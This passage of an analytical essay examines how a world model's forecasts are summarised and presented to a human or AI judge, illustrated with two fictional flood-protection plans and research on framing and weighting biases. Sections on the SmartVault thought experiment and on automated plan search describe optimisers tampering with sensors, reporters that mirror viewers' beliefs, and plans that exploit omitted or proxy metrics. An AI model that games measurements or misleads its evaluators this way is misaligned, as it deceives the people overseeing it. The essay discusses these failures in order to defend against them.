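# Presenting a world model's forecasts to a human or AI judge of outcomes

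## Why a forecast has to be rendered before it can be judged

A world model is a system that predicts what would happen if someone carried out a given action or plan. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. For instance, they can reason about whether a bridge would work before anyone builds it. Modern world models learn how an environment behaves from data such as video, sensor readings and records of actions and their results. Zhang and colleagues foresee their use in public planning, where a city could compare ways of responding to a crisis before it happens.

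Unlike an ordinary predictor, a world model makes predictions that depend on the action taken. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this action-conditioning and gives the example of predicting what would happen if one turned left instead of right. The model takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a probability distribution over the next state. A program draws one next state from that distribution, feeds it back in with the plan's next action, and repeats this until the end of the period of interest. The resulting chain of states is a rollout, one possible future. Another run draws different states and so produces a different rollout. (Some world models are deterministic and always return the same future. According to the survey, these may blur futures that are uncertain.) All the rollouts for one plan, together with their probabilities, make up the forecast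 for that plan.

### Two flood plans

A fictional city of 1,000,000 people has to decide how to protect itself from flooding over the next 20 years. Plan A is to build a sea wall, and Plan B is to raise buildings and set up an evacuation system. A world model produces 1,000 equally likely rollouts for each plan, and the city's analysts count the flood deaths in each rollout.

| Plan | Rollouts | Deaths in each | Contribution to expected deaths |
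|---|---|---|---|
| A: sea wall | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| A: sea wall | 20 | 500 | 10 |
| B: raised buildings and evacuation | 600 | 5 | 3 |
| B: raised buildings and evacuation | 400 | 20 | 8 |

Expected deaths (the average over all rollouts) are 10 under Plan A, 11 under Plan B, and 20 if the city does nothing. The two plans have nearly the same average but differ in almost every other respect, and a sensible person could prefer either. Under Plan A, nobody dies in 98% of futures, but flooding kills 500 people in a tail outcome, one that is improbable and extreme. Under Plan B, some people die in every future, but never more than 20.

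### From plan to verdict

Somebody has to say which forecast is better. This judge might be the city council, a panel of residents or a language model.

If the city skipped the world model and had the judge read the two proposals, the judge would have to guess at the consequences from documents written partly to persuade. The firm that wants to build the wall will write about "permanent protection", and the judge will guess with that phrase in mind. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for simulated outcomes because an evaluator who rates an AI system's advice on the spot relies on a guess about consequences, and the advice itself can sway that guess. Scoring predicted consequences reduces the proposer's influence on the verdict, but only if the world model receives the plan as a list of actions (a wall of this height, along this stretch of coast) and never reads the sales pitch.

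Written out, the procedure has five steps:

1. A proposer puts forward a plan, $a$.
2. The world model produces a forecast, $P(\text{future} \mid a)$, or $P_a$ for short.
3. A renderer, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns the forecast into something the judge can take in: $m = r(P_a)$. The rendering $m$ might be a paragraph, a chart or a film.
4. The judge returns a verdict, $J(m)$.
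5. The system chooses the plan with the highest verdict, $\arg\max_a J(r(P_a))$.

Step 3 reintroduces wording, and it can't be skipped. If each flood rollout holds one record per resident per year, it contains 20 million records, and the 2,000 rollouts across both plans contain 40 billion. A human judge who instead read a one-page account of each rollout, at two minutes a page, would need about 67 hours. A language model would finish much sooner, but each page would already be a rendering, because someone or something had to decide which of the 20 million records mattered enough to include.

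A rendering can fail by losing information. If different forecasts produce the same $m$, no judge can tell them apart. For example, if the rendering gives only expected deaths, Plan A is rendered as "10 deaths", and so is a plan under which exactly 10 people die in every future. A council that cares a great deal about avoiding mass-casualty floods could not use this rendering to choose between the two plans.

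A rendering can also fail by favoring one option. For example, these two sentences accurately describe the same pair of forecasts: "In 98% of futures, Plan A leads to fewer deaths than Plan B ever does," and "Plan A's worst case kills 25 times as many people as Plan B's." A council that reads only the first will probably build the wall, and one that reads only the second probably won't. A change of verdict caused by presenting the same forecast differently is called a framing effect.

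### What the judge gets to see in existing designs

The closest precedent for this pipeline is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. A predictor takes the camera's view of the room and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Most of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the predicted footage instead. The designers train a model to imitate those judgments, then search for action sequences whose predicted footage the model scores highly.

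The search may settle on a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, while the footage still looks perfect. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage so well, but the people scoring the footage never learn of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter version, in which a planner that always goes for the most happy humans could end up with humans who only look happy on the cameras.

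More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those too. They would rather train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a system that answers from the information in the predictor gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. This training data therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, which give different answers exactly when the footage is misleading. A renderer that learns from people's ratings of its summaries seems to face the same ambiguity.

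Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a working system roughly like this, with a language model as the world model. Given a piece of advice, the model lists events that could follow from it, then events that could follow from those, and rates each one's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. The program ranks the events by these ratings and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. It then prompts the model to predict how particular groups of people would fare, and adds a summary of the most critical events. A language model uses all this to revise the advice. The revised advice won more than 70% of comparisons on average against strong baselines on existing safety benchmarks, so even a heavily trimmed forecast contains useful information.

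The trimming could still do harm in a case like the sea wall. A flood with a 2% chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance would presumably both be labeled "low". The search also stops once every event at a given depth is unlikely, so it could stop at the wall's failure and leave out the 500 deaths.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that is meant to leave the predictor with no stake in its answers. The method uses a fixed body of data and doesn't reward the predictor for what its predictions bring about once people use them. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate the probability that a candidate action will cause specific harms, and withholds the output if the risk exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set threshold.

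Suppose the predictor is perfectly honest and the city asks it about both flood plans. If the harm on the list is "flooding kills more than 100 people", the answers are 2% for Plan A and 0% for Plan B. If the harm is "flooding kills anyone", the answers are 2% for Plan A and 100% for Plan B. Whoever writes the list of harms can therefore change which plan looks safer, even though none of the predictor's answers is false.

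Step 5 of the pipeline makes this problem more dangerous than it seems when only two plans are compared. If a rendering counts deaths only among city residents, a plan that diverts floodwater onto villages outside the city could get a perfect score. Engineers who draw up two plans in good faith are unlikely to propose such a plan. An automated search through a million plans may well find it, because the search keeps whichever plan scores best, and harm left out of the rendering doesn't lower a plan's score.

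### Three sources of error

A bad verdict can come from a wrong forecast, from a rendering that loses or tilts what matters, or from a judge with poor values or reasoning. To keep these apart, let $P^{\text{true}}$ be the real probabilities of the futures under a plan. Let $V$ be the score that good values and sound reasoning would assign, and let $J^*(P)$ be the verdict this particular judge would reach after somehow absorbing the whole forecast. Then the total error is

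$$J(r(P)) - V(P^{\text{true}}) = \underbrace{[J(r(P)) - J^*(P)]}_{\text{rendering}} + \underbrace{[J^*(P) - V(P)]}_{\text{judge}} + \underbrace{[V(P) - V(P^{\text{true}})]}_{\text{forecast}}$$

This breakdown is only a way to account for errors. Nobody can observe $V$ directly, and the errors can cancel, but each term calls for a different repair. If the sea wall would really fail in 100 futures out of 1,000, and the model forecasts a different number, the city needs a better world model. If the council reads the full table and discounts deaths in poor districts, the fault is the council's, and no chart will fix it. The rendering term covers a council that would pick Plan B after a week with the table but picks Plan A after two minutes with a summary. The council's psychology contributes to that error, since phrasing alone would not change a perfectly steady reader's verdict, but the summary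 is something the city can change by tomorrow.

A good-looking rendering can also hide a bad forecast. Zhang and colleagues call one form of this the visual plausibility trap. An AI-generated video may show convincing fire or flowing water that violates the laws of physics, and a generated building can look sound without being structurally stable.

Forecast errors matter more once a system acts on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In experiments with AI agents, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving a world model's predictions a larger part in safety checks did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the checks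 could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The predictions may have been wrong, or the agents may have used good predictions poorly, and the result alone doesn't show which.

### How good the forecasts are

Machine forecasts are now good enough to be worth rendering well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual people still have some edge, as four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes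 a similar near tie on a separate benchmark, with the caveat that its human predictions date from 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who had doubted the machines a year before, suggests that the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

Contests of this kind mostly ask whether some event will happen. To choose between plans, the council has to ask a harder question about how the future would differ if the city acted differently. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on "if X, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts still place them below the best human forecasters on such questions. Even a correct answer can mislead the council, which needs to know the effect of building a sea wall. Cities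 tend to build sea walls when they expect terrible storms, so news that a city is building one may be a reason to predict more drownings, even though the wall itself saves lives.

The most direct evidence on effects comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models preregistered study plans, nearly all for randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model tested, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome over 862 forecasts, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' 80% intervals contained the reported result about 80% of the time.

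That is encouraging for effects of ordinary size in ordinary trials. It is much weaker support for a 2% chance of 500 deaths over two decades, which no trial measures and one city's history could hardly confirm or refute. In the flood example, the rollouts are assumed to be correct, so any fault in the verdict comes from the rendering or the judge.

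## Choosing which outcomes and statistics to report

Even when the forecast is right, the renderer has to select which outcomes to report (deaths, ruined homes, cost, the loss of a beach) and which statistic to use to summarize each outcome's 1,000 values. The choice of statistic is easier to study because it can change the verdict even when deaths are the only outcome.

If a plan's 1,000 rollouts are sorted from fewest deaths to most, the median is the number of deaths halfway along, the 95th percentile is the number in the 950th rollout, and the 99th percentile is the number in the 990th.

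| Flood deaths | Plan A (sea wall) | Plan B (raised buildings and evacuation) | Plan with fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 11 | A |
| Median | 0 | 5 | A |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 20 | A |
| 99th percentile | 500 | 20 | B |

The winner changes between the last two rows because Plan A's bad futures only start at the 981st rollout. If a council asks for a "reasonable worst case" and gets the 95th percentile, it will read that the wall's is 0 deaths. A 95% interval wouldn't help, since its upper end is usually the 97.5th percentile, which is also 0.

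Adding the 99th percentile fixes this case, but an automated search can get around it. Suppose the search finds a Plan C in which 1,000 people die in each of 9 rollouts and nobody dies in the other 991. Plan C has a mean of 9 deaths, and its median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile are all 0, so it matches or beats both other plans on every row of the table. The average over the worst 1% of rollouts, called expected shortfall in finance, is harder to get around. It is 900 deaths for Plan C, 500 for Plan A and 20 for Plan B.

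### When a summary loses nothing

A summary loses nothing for a particular judge if that judge would give the same verdict on any two forecasts that share the summary. Write $J^*(P)$, as before, for the verdict the judge would reach after absorbing the whole forecast $P$. The condition is then

$$r(P) = r(Q) \;\Rightarrow\; J^*(P) = J^*(Q) \quad \text{for all forecasts } P \text{ and } Q.$$

Any two forecasts with the same summary then get the same verdict. Statisticians call a summary of data "sufficient" when the rest of the data adds no information about the quantity they want to estimate. Here, the verdict takes the place of that quantity.

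Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the judge's values. Take a judge who wants to minimize expected harm, $E[h(D)]$, where $D$ is the number of deaths and $h$ converts deaths into harm. If harm is proportional to deaths, the mean is sufficient and Plan A wins narrowly, 10 to 11. But a judge might think that 500 deaths in one night are much worse than 500 deaths spread over many floods, because they would overwhelm the hospitals and empty whole streets. If harm grows with the square of deaths, the scores are

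$$\text{A: } 0.02 \times 500^2 = 5{,}000 \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 5^2 + 0.4 \times 20^2 = 175$$

and the mean points this judge to the wrong plan. (The mean and the variance together would be sufficient here, because the expected square is the squared mean plus the variance.) It takes far less aversion to disaster than this to reverse the verdict. If harm equals deaths to the power of 1.03, Plan B already wins, 11.90 to 12.05.

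The statistician David Blackwell used "experiment" to mean anything that produces a signal about an unknown state of the world. Experiment X is at least as informative as experiment Y if someone could generate Y's signal from X's signal alone, perhaps by adding random noise. In the early 1950s, Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, can do at least as well with X as with Y. A council with the full list of deaths can calculate the mean, so an ideal reasoner never does worse with the list than with the mean. But nobody can calculate the 99th percentile from the mean, or the mean from the 99th percentile, so which of those is more useful depends on the decision maker's goals and prior beliefs.

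The theorem applies to decision makers who can ignore surplus information without effort. A council with two minutes to read can't do that, so someone still has to shorten the list. To shorten it without losing information the council needs, the renderer must already know what the council cares about. But the city brought in the council because nobody had managed to write those values down. A renderer who knew $h$ exactly could calculate the verdict without the council.

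Partial knowledge of the judge's values still helps. If a judge cares only about the total number of deaths, it is enough to report how many futures end with each death toll, whatever the shape of $h$. For the two flood plans, this takes one sentence. That sentence is not enough for a judge who also cares about who dies, or about whether the deaths come in one night or over 20 years. It is also not enough for a judge who cares about the beach, which no statistic about deaths describes.

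### Splitting one outcome into several rows

Research in decision analysis suggests that if a report lists everything anyone might care about, the layout of the list affects the judge's verdict. In the most common decision analysis methods, people score each option on several attributes, weight each attribute by its importance, and add up the weighted scores.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes belonging to three objectives. The objectives stayed the same, but the number of attributes describing them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect appeared under several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from overall judgments of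 the options. A council's verdict is also an overall judgment, so the effect on a council may be somewhat smaller too.

*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five experiments on splitting, and all five found a difference between split and unsplit objectives. The difference appeared even when experimenters had told people to avoid it. One of the five, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), used a real decision about regulating a lake and river system and tested local residents as well as students.

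One proposed cause, put forward in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, is that the numbers people give mostly reflect the order of importance and only partly its strength. Imagine a resident who habitually gives 100 points to the most important row, 90 to the next, and so on down in tens. With rows for deaths, cost and the beach, deaths get 100 points out of 270, or 37% of the weight. Now split deaths into "deaths of residents" and "deaths of rescue workers", and suppose the resident ranks these two rows at the top. Together they get 190 points out of 340, or 56%, although the resident's values haven't changed. (Splitting can also lower the weight that a particular person gives, which group averages hide.)

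*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* gives a different explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. The evidence for this pull toward equal weights is mixed. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, 146 university students compared ways of travelling, and the pull was stronger under some weighting methods than others. Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of it in real environmental and energy decisions.

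Grouping the rows under headings may introduce a different bias. With grouping, people first divide the weight among headings such as "safety" and "money", and then divide each heading's share among its rows. Marttunen and colleagues looked at 61 real cases, most of which used this kind of grouping, and found signs that people are reluctant to give any heading a very high or very low weight. A row that shares its heading with many others therefore ends up with less. Weights also get smaller as the list gets longer. In cases with at most five bottom-level objectives, 90% of the weights were above 0.1, while in cases with more than 15 only 8% were. Much of that is arithmetic, since the weights must add up to one, but deaths could still get little weight in a very thorough report.

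Splitting an outcome across several lines can also affect how people weigh possible futures. Plan A's 20 bad rollouts could appear on one line ("wall fails, 500 deaths, 2%") or on two ("water tops the wall, 500 deaths, 1%" and "wall cracks, 500 deaths, 1%"). Guhling (2026) proposes that an outcome can get more weight when it appears more often in a display, and that its position has a separate effect.

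None of this research shows how many rows would be neutral. As Marttunen and colleagues point out, when two methods produce different weights, nobody can know which set better reflects what people really think. A firm that wants to sell the city a wall can therefore defend whichever list of outcomes favors the wall.

### Judging plans singly or side by side

An accurate, clear number can still have little influence if the reader can't tell whether it is good. Most residents know that fewer flood deaths are better, but few could say whether 11 deaths over 20 years is a good result for a city of a million.

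Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested how people use numbers that are hard to judge without a comparison. In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. The students knew what a good grade was, but had nothing to compare 70 programs with until they saw the other candidate's 10. The evidence for a preference in the side-by-side condition was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between conditions was highly significant.

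Hsee then showed that giving people the range of a statistic can remove a reversal. In a study of 202 students, one CD player had better sound and the other held more discs. Sound quality was given as total harmonic distortion, which few people can interpret. Some students were also told that distortion on most models ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst), and the reversal disappeared for them.

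| Average price students would pay | Better sound (0.003%, 5 discs) | More discs (0.01%, 20 discs) |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen singly | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen singly | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range was enough to make the judgments of single players agree with the side-by-side ones.

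Some benchmarks help readers judge a number more than others. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score between 1,100 and 1,400. When students knew only the score, average ratings barely rose with it, from 5.13 to 5.84. When they also knew that the average score was 1,250, ratings fell into two groups, about 4.6 for scores below the average and 6.6 for scores above it. When they knew the best and worst possible scores, ratings ranged from 3.04 to 8.30. The city's figure of 20 expected deaths if it does nothing would probably work like the exam average. Readers would see that 10 and 11 deaths are both improvements, but would give little weight to the difference between them.

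People who see options separately can even rate a plainly better one lower. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) mostly replicated Hsee's results in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. A conference talk on the replication, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that the effect appeared in all three studies among 403 participants, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

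The same flaw could affect how a judge scores a plan that protects more of the city, if the plan's rendering mentions a few streets that can't be saved. The five-step procedure makes this more likely because $J(m)$ takes one rendering at a time, so the judge never sees two plans together, even if it scores thousands. These experiments tested people, mostly students, so they don't show whether a language model would make the same reversals.

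The side-by-side verdict may not always be the right one. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about a dispute between neighbors in which one settlement gave $600 to the participant and $800 to the neighbor, and another gave $500 to each. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. The comparison draws attention to the extra $100, but the participant would then have to live next door to someone who got $200 more, so it isn't obvious which judgment is mistaken.

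### When the reported number is a sensor reading

So far we have assumed that the world model has a variable for deaths. A learned model may not have one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the vault that guards a diamond. A person thinks of the diamond as being inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The model might instead have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. To translate from the model's variables to the person's categories, a program would search the points for the diamond, then check which category its location falls under. This program is easy to write for someone who knows what the model's variables stand for, but usually nobody knows that for a large trained network.

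Training a reporting system on people's answers may not make it honest, because even if those answers are all correct, a system that imitates a viewer's beliefs could give the same ones as an honest system. Christiano and colleagues add that if people sometimes make mistakes, the imitator does better because it also reproduces the mistakes.

A renderer can avoid the translation by reporting something the model predicts directly, such as a camera image or a database entry. But this raises the camera problem, because a plan can produce good readings even when the actual outcome is bad. Hubinger and colleagues extend the idea to language models, whose "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text and collects the text for training. A world model built on a language model therefore directly predicts what people would write about a flood.

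Suppose the city's model learned from the official register of flood deaths. If an elderly evacuee dies of heart failure in a shelter three weeks after the storm, officials may record the death as heart disease. The model could then predict every entry correctly and still undercount the deaths the flood caused. A search that minimizes registered deaths could therefore favor plans under which people die later, elsewhere, or of causes that aren't recorded as flood-related.

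Judges may not correct for this themselves. Marttunen and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions, an indirect measure, compared with illness, which the policy was meant to reduce. A second measure that doesn't depend on the first would help the flood council. For example, deaths from all causes, compared with an ordinary year, would include the evacuee in the shelter.

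Some proposed remedies don't require more sensors. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A reporting system that imitates a viewer must give the same answers for both worlds, so the proposal rewards systems whose answers differ between them. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason why predicted footage shows the diamond in place, then testing whether a new prediction shows it there for the same reason. For the flood plans, the equivalent test would check whether a low death count results from dry streets and successful evacuations, as it normally would.

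### What to put in front of the council

A reasonable summary of the two flood plans would give expected deaths, the chance that anyone dies, and average deaths in the worst 1% of futures, since no single figure is enough for every judge. The last figure should be compulsory because it is the one the wall's promoters would most like to omit. The city could include it in a template, fixed in advance, that lists what every rendering must contain.

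A table with three figures about deaths and one about cost could bias the verdict toward safety if readers treat each row as a separate consideration. To avoid this, some analysts in Marttunen and colleagues' review had people weight the main objectives before seeing what each one contained. The council could similarly decide how much it would pay to prevent a death before it sees the table.

The plans should appear side by side, along with the do-nothing figure and the best and worst values among all the plans considered. When a search covers a million plans, they can't all be shown together, but every rendering can include those benchmarks, and the last few candidates can appear on one page. If the council judges a plan very differently when it sees it alone than when it sees it beside the others, it should find out which figure caused the change before voting.

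The city should also keep the rollouts themselves, because a page of averages leaves out details that people may ask about later. At 100 bytes each, the 40 billion records take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If somebody asks a year later how many of the dead lived in the poorest district, or whether the villages downstream flooded, the analysts can calculate the answer from the records, provided the model tracked those details.

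## Turning rollouts into text, pictures or labels

A table of averages shows the council how many people die under each plan, but not how they die or what might have saved them. To find that out, someone has to examine individual rollouts. A renderer can turn a rollout's records into a written account, a film, or a single label such as "acceptable". People who build AI agents face the same choice when they want one model to judge what another did or is about to do. Some have changed the rendering while keeping most other things the same, so their results give some idea of how much the choice matters.

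In most of these experiments, a judge decides whether an agent completed a task, such as hiding certain rows of a spreadsheet. These tasks have right answers, so researchers can count the judge's mistakes. The choice between the flood plans has no agreed right answer, so the experiments are evidence only about whether a judge can work out what happened. The council has to do that before it can weigh the plans.

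### Reporting what changed

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) built Behavior Judge, a system in which a language model that can read images picks the best of an AI agent's ten attempts at the same computer task. Each attempt takes up to 100 steps. The attempts are recordings of what the agent did, not forecasts, so it is easier to see what the rendering contributes without forecast errors interfering.

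The renderer in this system is also a language model, and it works through an attempt one action at a time:

1. A program saves a screenshot from just before the action and marks the spot where the agent is about to click.
2. The program saves another screenshot three seconds after the action, which gives slow pages time to load, and enlarges the area around the pointer.
3. The language model receives both screenshots and the action, and writes down what changed. (An agent may believe that it saved a file when its click missed the Save button, and the enlarged picture should reveal this.)
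4. The program strings the relevant facts together into a narrative and attaches the first and last screenshots.

The judge then reads all ten narratives together and chooses one. The researchers compared this with three other ways of presenting the attempts, using ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini at each of 361 tasks.

| What the judge received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
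| A summary of 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| A separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| A narrative of changes | 60.2% |

An average single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time, so choosing among ten helped whatever the judge received. Narratives of changes beat the best alternative by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks out of 361, but the researchers give no margin of error for that gap. The gap between narratives and captions probably comes from comparing each screenshot with the one before. It can't come from choosing text over pictures, because both are text. The test was less fair to pictures, because the judge had room for only 50 screenshots, or five per attempt, and five moments from a long attempt will leave things out in any medium.

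Another of their experiments separates the narrator from the judge. The attempts came from Qwen3, a smaller model that succeeded 33.3% of the time on its own.

| Tasks completed | Qwen3 judges | GPT-5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 narrates | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 narrates | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A better narrator added 3.8 points when the judge was weak and 2.1 when it was strong. A better judge added more, 8.5 points with the weaker narrator and 6.8 with the better one. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, so the gaps between renderings may be smaller today.

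Reading the attempts together also seems to help. An adapted version of WebJudge, an existing judge, scored each attempt separately from 1 to 5. With ten attempts per task, it reached only 50.4%, barely better than picking an attempt at random. The two judges differ in other ways, but the result fits the earlier advice to show the flood plans side by side.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea for predicted outcomes. They trained a language model to predict what a website would show after each action an agent was considering, partly to stop agents from making mistakes they couldn't undo, such as repeatedly buying a non-refundable plane ticket. A text outline of a page runs to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but a click usually changes only a small part of the page, so the model learned to predict a description of the changes.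 To make training examples, a program matched the elements of a page before and after a click and listed the additions, deletions and updates, which a language model then turned into plain sentences. At each step, another model scored the predicted outcomes, and the agent took the action with the highest score.

In a test on 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 22.0% of the time with predictions of what would change on the page, 18.0% with no predictions, and 14.5% with predictions of the whole page. The format may not fully explain why whole-page predictions did worse than none, because a model may also predict a whole page less accurately than it predicts the changes.

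At least one newer system shows almost no gap between page outlines and plain language. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on more than a million browsing records that can predict either format. With the same world model and judge (GPT-4o), an agent scored 65.5 on a set of web tasks when the judge read outlines and 65.2 when it read plain language. Without any predictions, it scored 64.3. The standard error on this benchmark is about 1.9 points, so these three scores are practically the same. Plain language still had the advantage of being short, which left room to compare five possible actions at once, while full HTML pages left room for only two.

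A renderer can also generate the changes first and then use them to build the full description. The world model in *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a web page will change, then applies those changes to the current page to build the next one. When an action altered only part of a page, the predicted changes matched the real ones 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a substantially different page. GPT-5 graded the predictions for those pages 3.4 out of 4 on average and judged about 12% of them completely wrong. The flood model might have a similar weakness. Little in the city changes in a year without a storm, but nearly everything changes when the wall fails, so the model's descriptions could be least reliable in the 20 rollouts that matter most.

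A description of changes also leaves out whatever stays the same. Suppose one poor district floods every winter and would keep flooding under both plans. An account of what each plan changes wouldn't mention the flooding, and the council might never ask whether a third plan could help. Behavior Judge partly avoids this by attaching the first and last screenshots. The city could do the same by starting each narrative with a description of the city today and ending it with one of the city 20 years later.

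The choice between text and pictures can also come later. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a world model from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, represents phone, browser and desktop screens as structured text instead of pixels. In one example, an agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone, and the model predicts the next screen as HTML, which a program draws as a picture. If the flood model's rollouts are records of streets, water levels and people, the city can make both a paragraph and a map from the same rollout and check that they agree.

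### When the narrator makes mistakes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also examined Behavior Judge's wrong choices. On 159 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, so the judge's choice determined whether the task succeeded. The benchmark's automatic checks marked 78.4% of the judge's choices as correct. The checks accept only one solution per task, so the figure rose to 92.8% when people reviewed the disputed cases, leaving 12 real failures.

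In eight of these, the narrator misread the screen. In one, a user wanted a photo with more vibrant colors, and the agent set the vibrancy to −17.0. The narrator missed the minus sign and reported 17.0, a value that a successful attempt might have produced. Enlarging the picture did little to prevent such errors. In a flood report, a lost minus sign could turn 50 fewer deaths into 50 more. But the flood model's output is already numerical, so a program can copy the figures from the records, and a language model needs to write only the sentences around them.

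The other four failures involved attempts where the agent handed part of the work to a helper that writes code. One task was to hide every row containing "N/A". In one attempt, the helper did this in a single step, and the agent checked the result and stopped. In another, the agent didn't notice that the helper had changed the file, and started over by hand. The judge chose the second attempt, where the many clicks had produced a long, reasonable-sounding narrative. The single step of code in the first attempt had produced very little narrative.

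This looks like a framing effect in a language-model judge, and the flood plans could easily trigger it. In 98% of Plan A's rollouts the wall holds, so there is almost nothing to narrate. Every rollout of Plan B has warnings, buses, crowded shelters and a few deaths. A judge that rewards detailed accounts of people acting sensibly would mistakenly favor Plan B. Another judge might make the opposite mistake and penalize Plan B for all that trouble.

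### Narration or a label

A label is much shorter than a narrative, and for a fixed purpose it can work just as well. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, tested what happens when the purpose changes. Their system, FOREWARN, helps a robot arm choose between ways of picking something up. It uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also take in images. The world model takes in camera images and compresses each scene into a latent state, a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. The system chooses a movement as follows:

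1. The robot's control program proposes 100 ways of moving the arm, and a clustering program merges them into 6 distinct plans.
2. For each plan, the world model predicts a series of 64 future latent states.
3. The system keeps a quarter of those states, and a small trained layer converts them into a form that the vision-language model can use.
4. The vision-language model narrates the predicted future, for example by writing that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
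5. The same model reads all six narrations together with the user's instruction and picks a plan.

Step 4 needs training because no off-the-shelf model can read another model's latent states. The researchers wrote narrations of recorded attempts by hand, including details such as where the gripper touched the object, and trained the model to produce these narrations in answer to a question about the latent states.

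Human labelers compared the narrations with what really happened and judged 82% of them correct. The researchers also had the world model turn its latent states back into images and asked GPT-4o to narrate those, and only 35% of its narrations were correct. This doesn't show that latent states are a better medium than pictures, because the Llama model that read the latent states, unlike GPT-4o, had been trained on this task. Both models are also old, and a current one would probably do better with the images.

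Comparing narration with labels is more informative. As one alternative to narration, the researchers trained a classifier to label each predicted future a success or a failure. As another, they trained the vision-language model to pick the successful plans directly from the latent states, without narration. They tested every method on three tasks (picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and putting a fork in a bowl), first with the instructions used in training and then with new ones.

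| Average success over the three tasks | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
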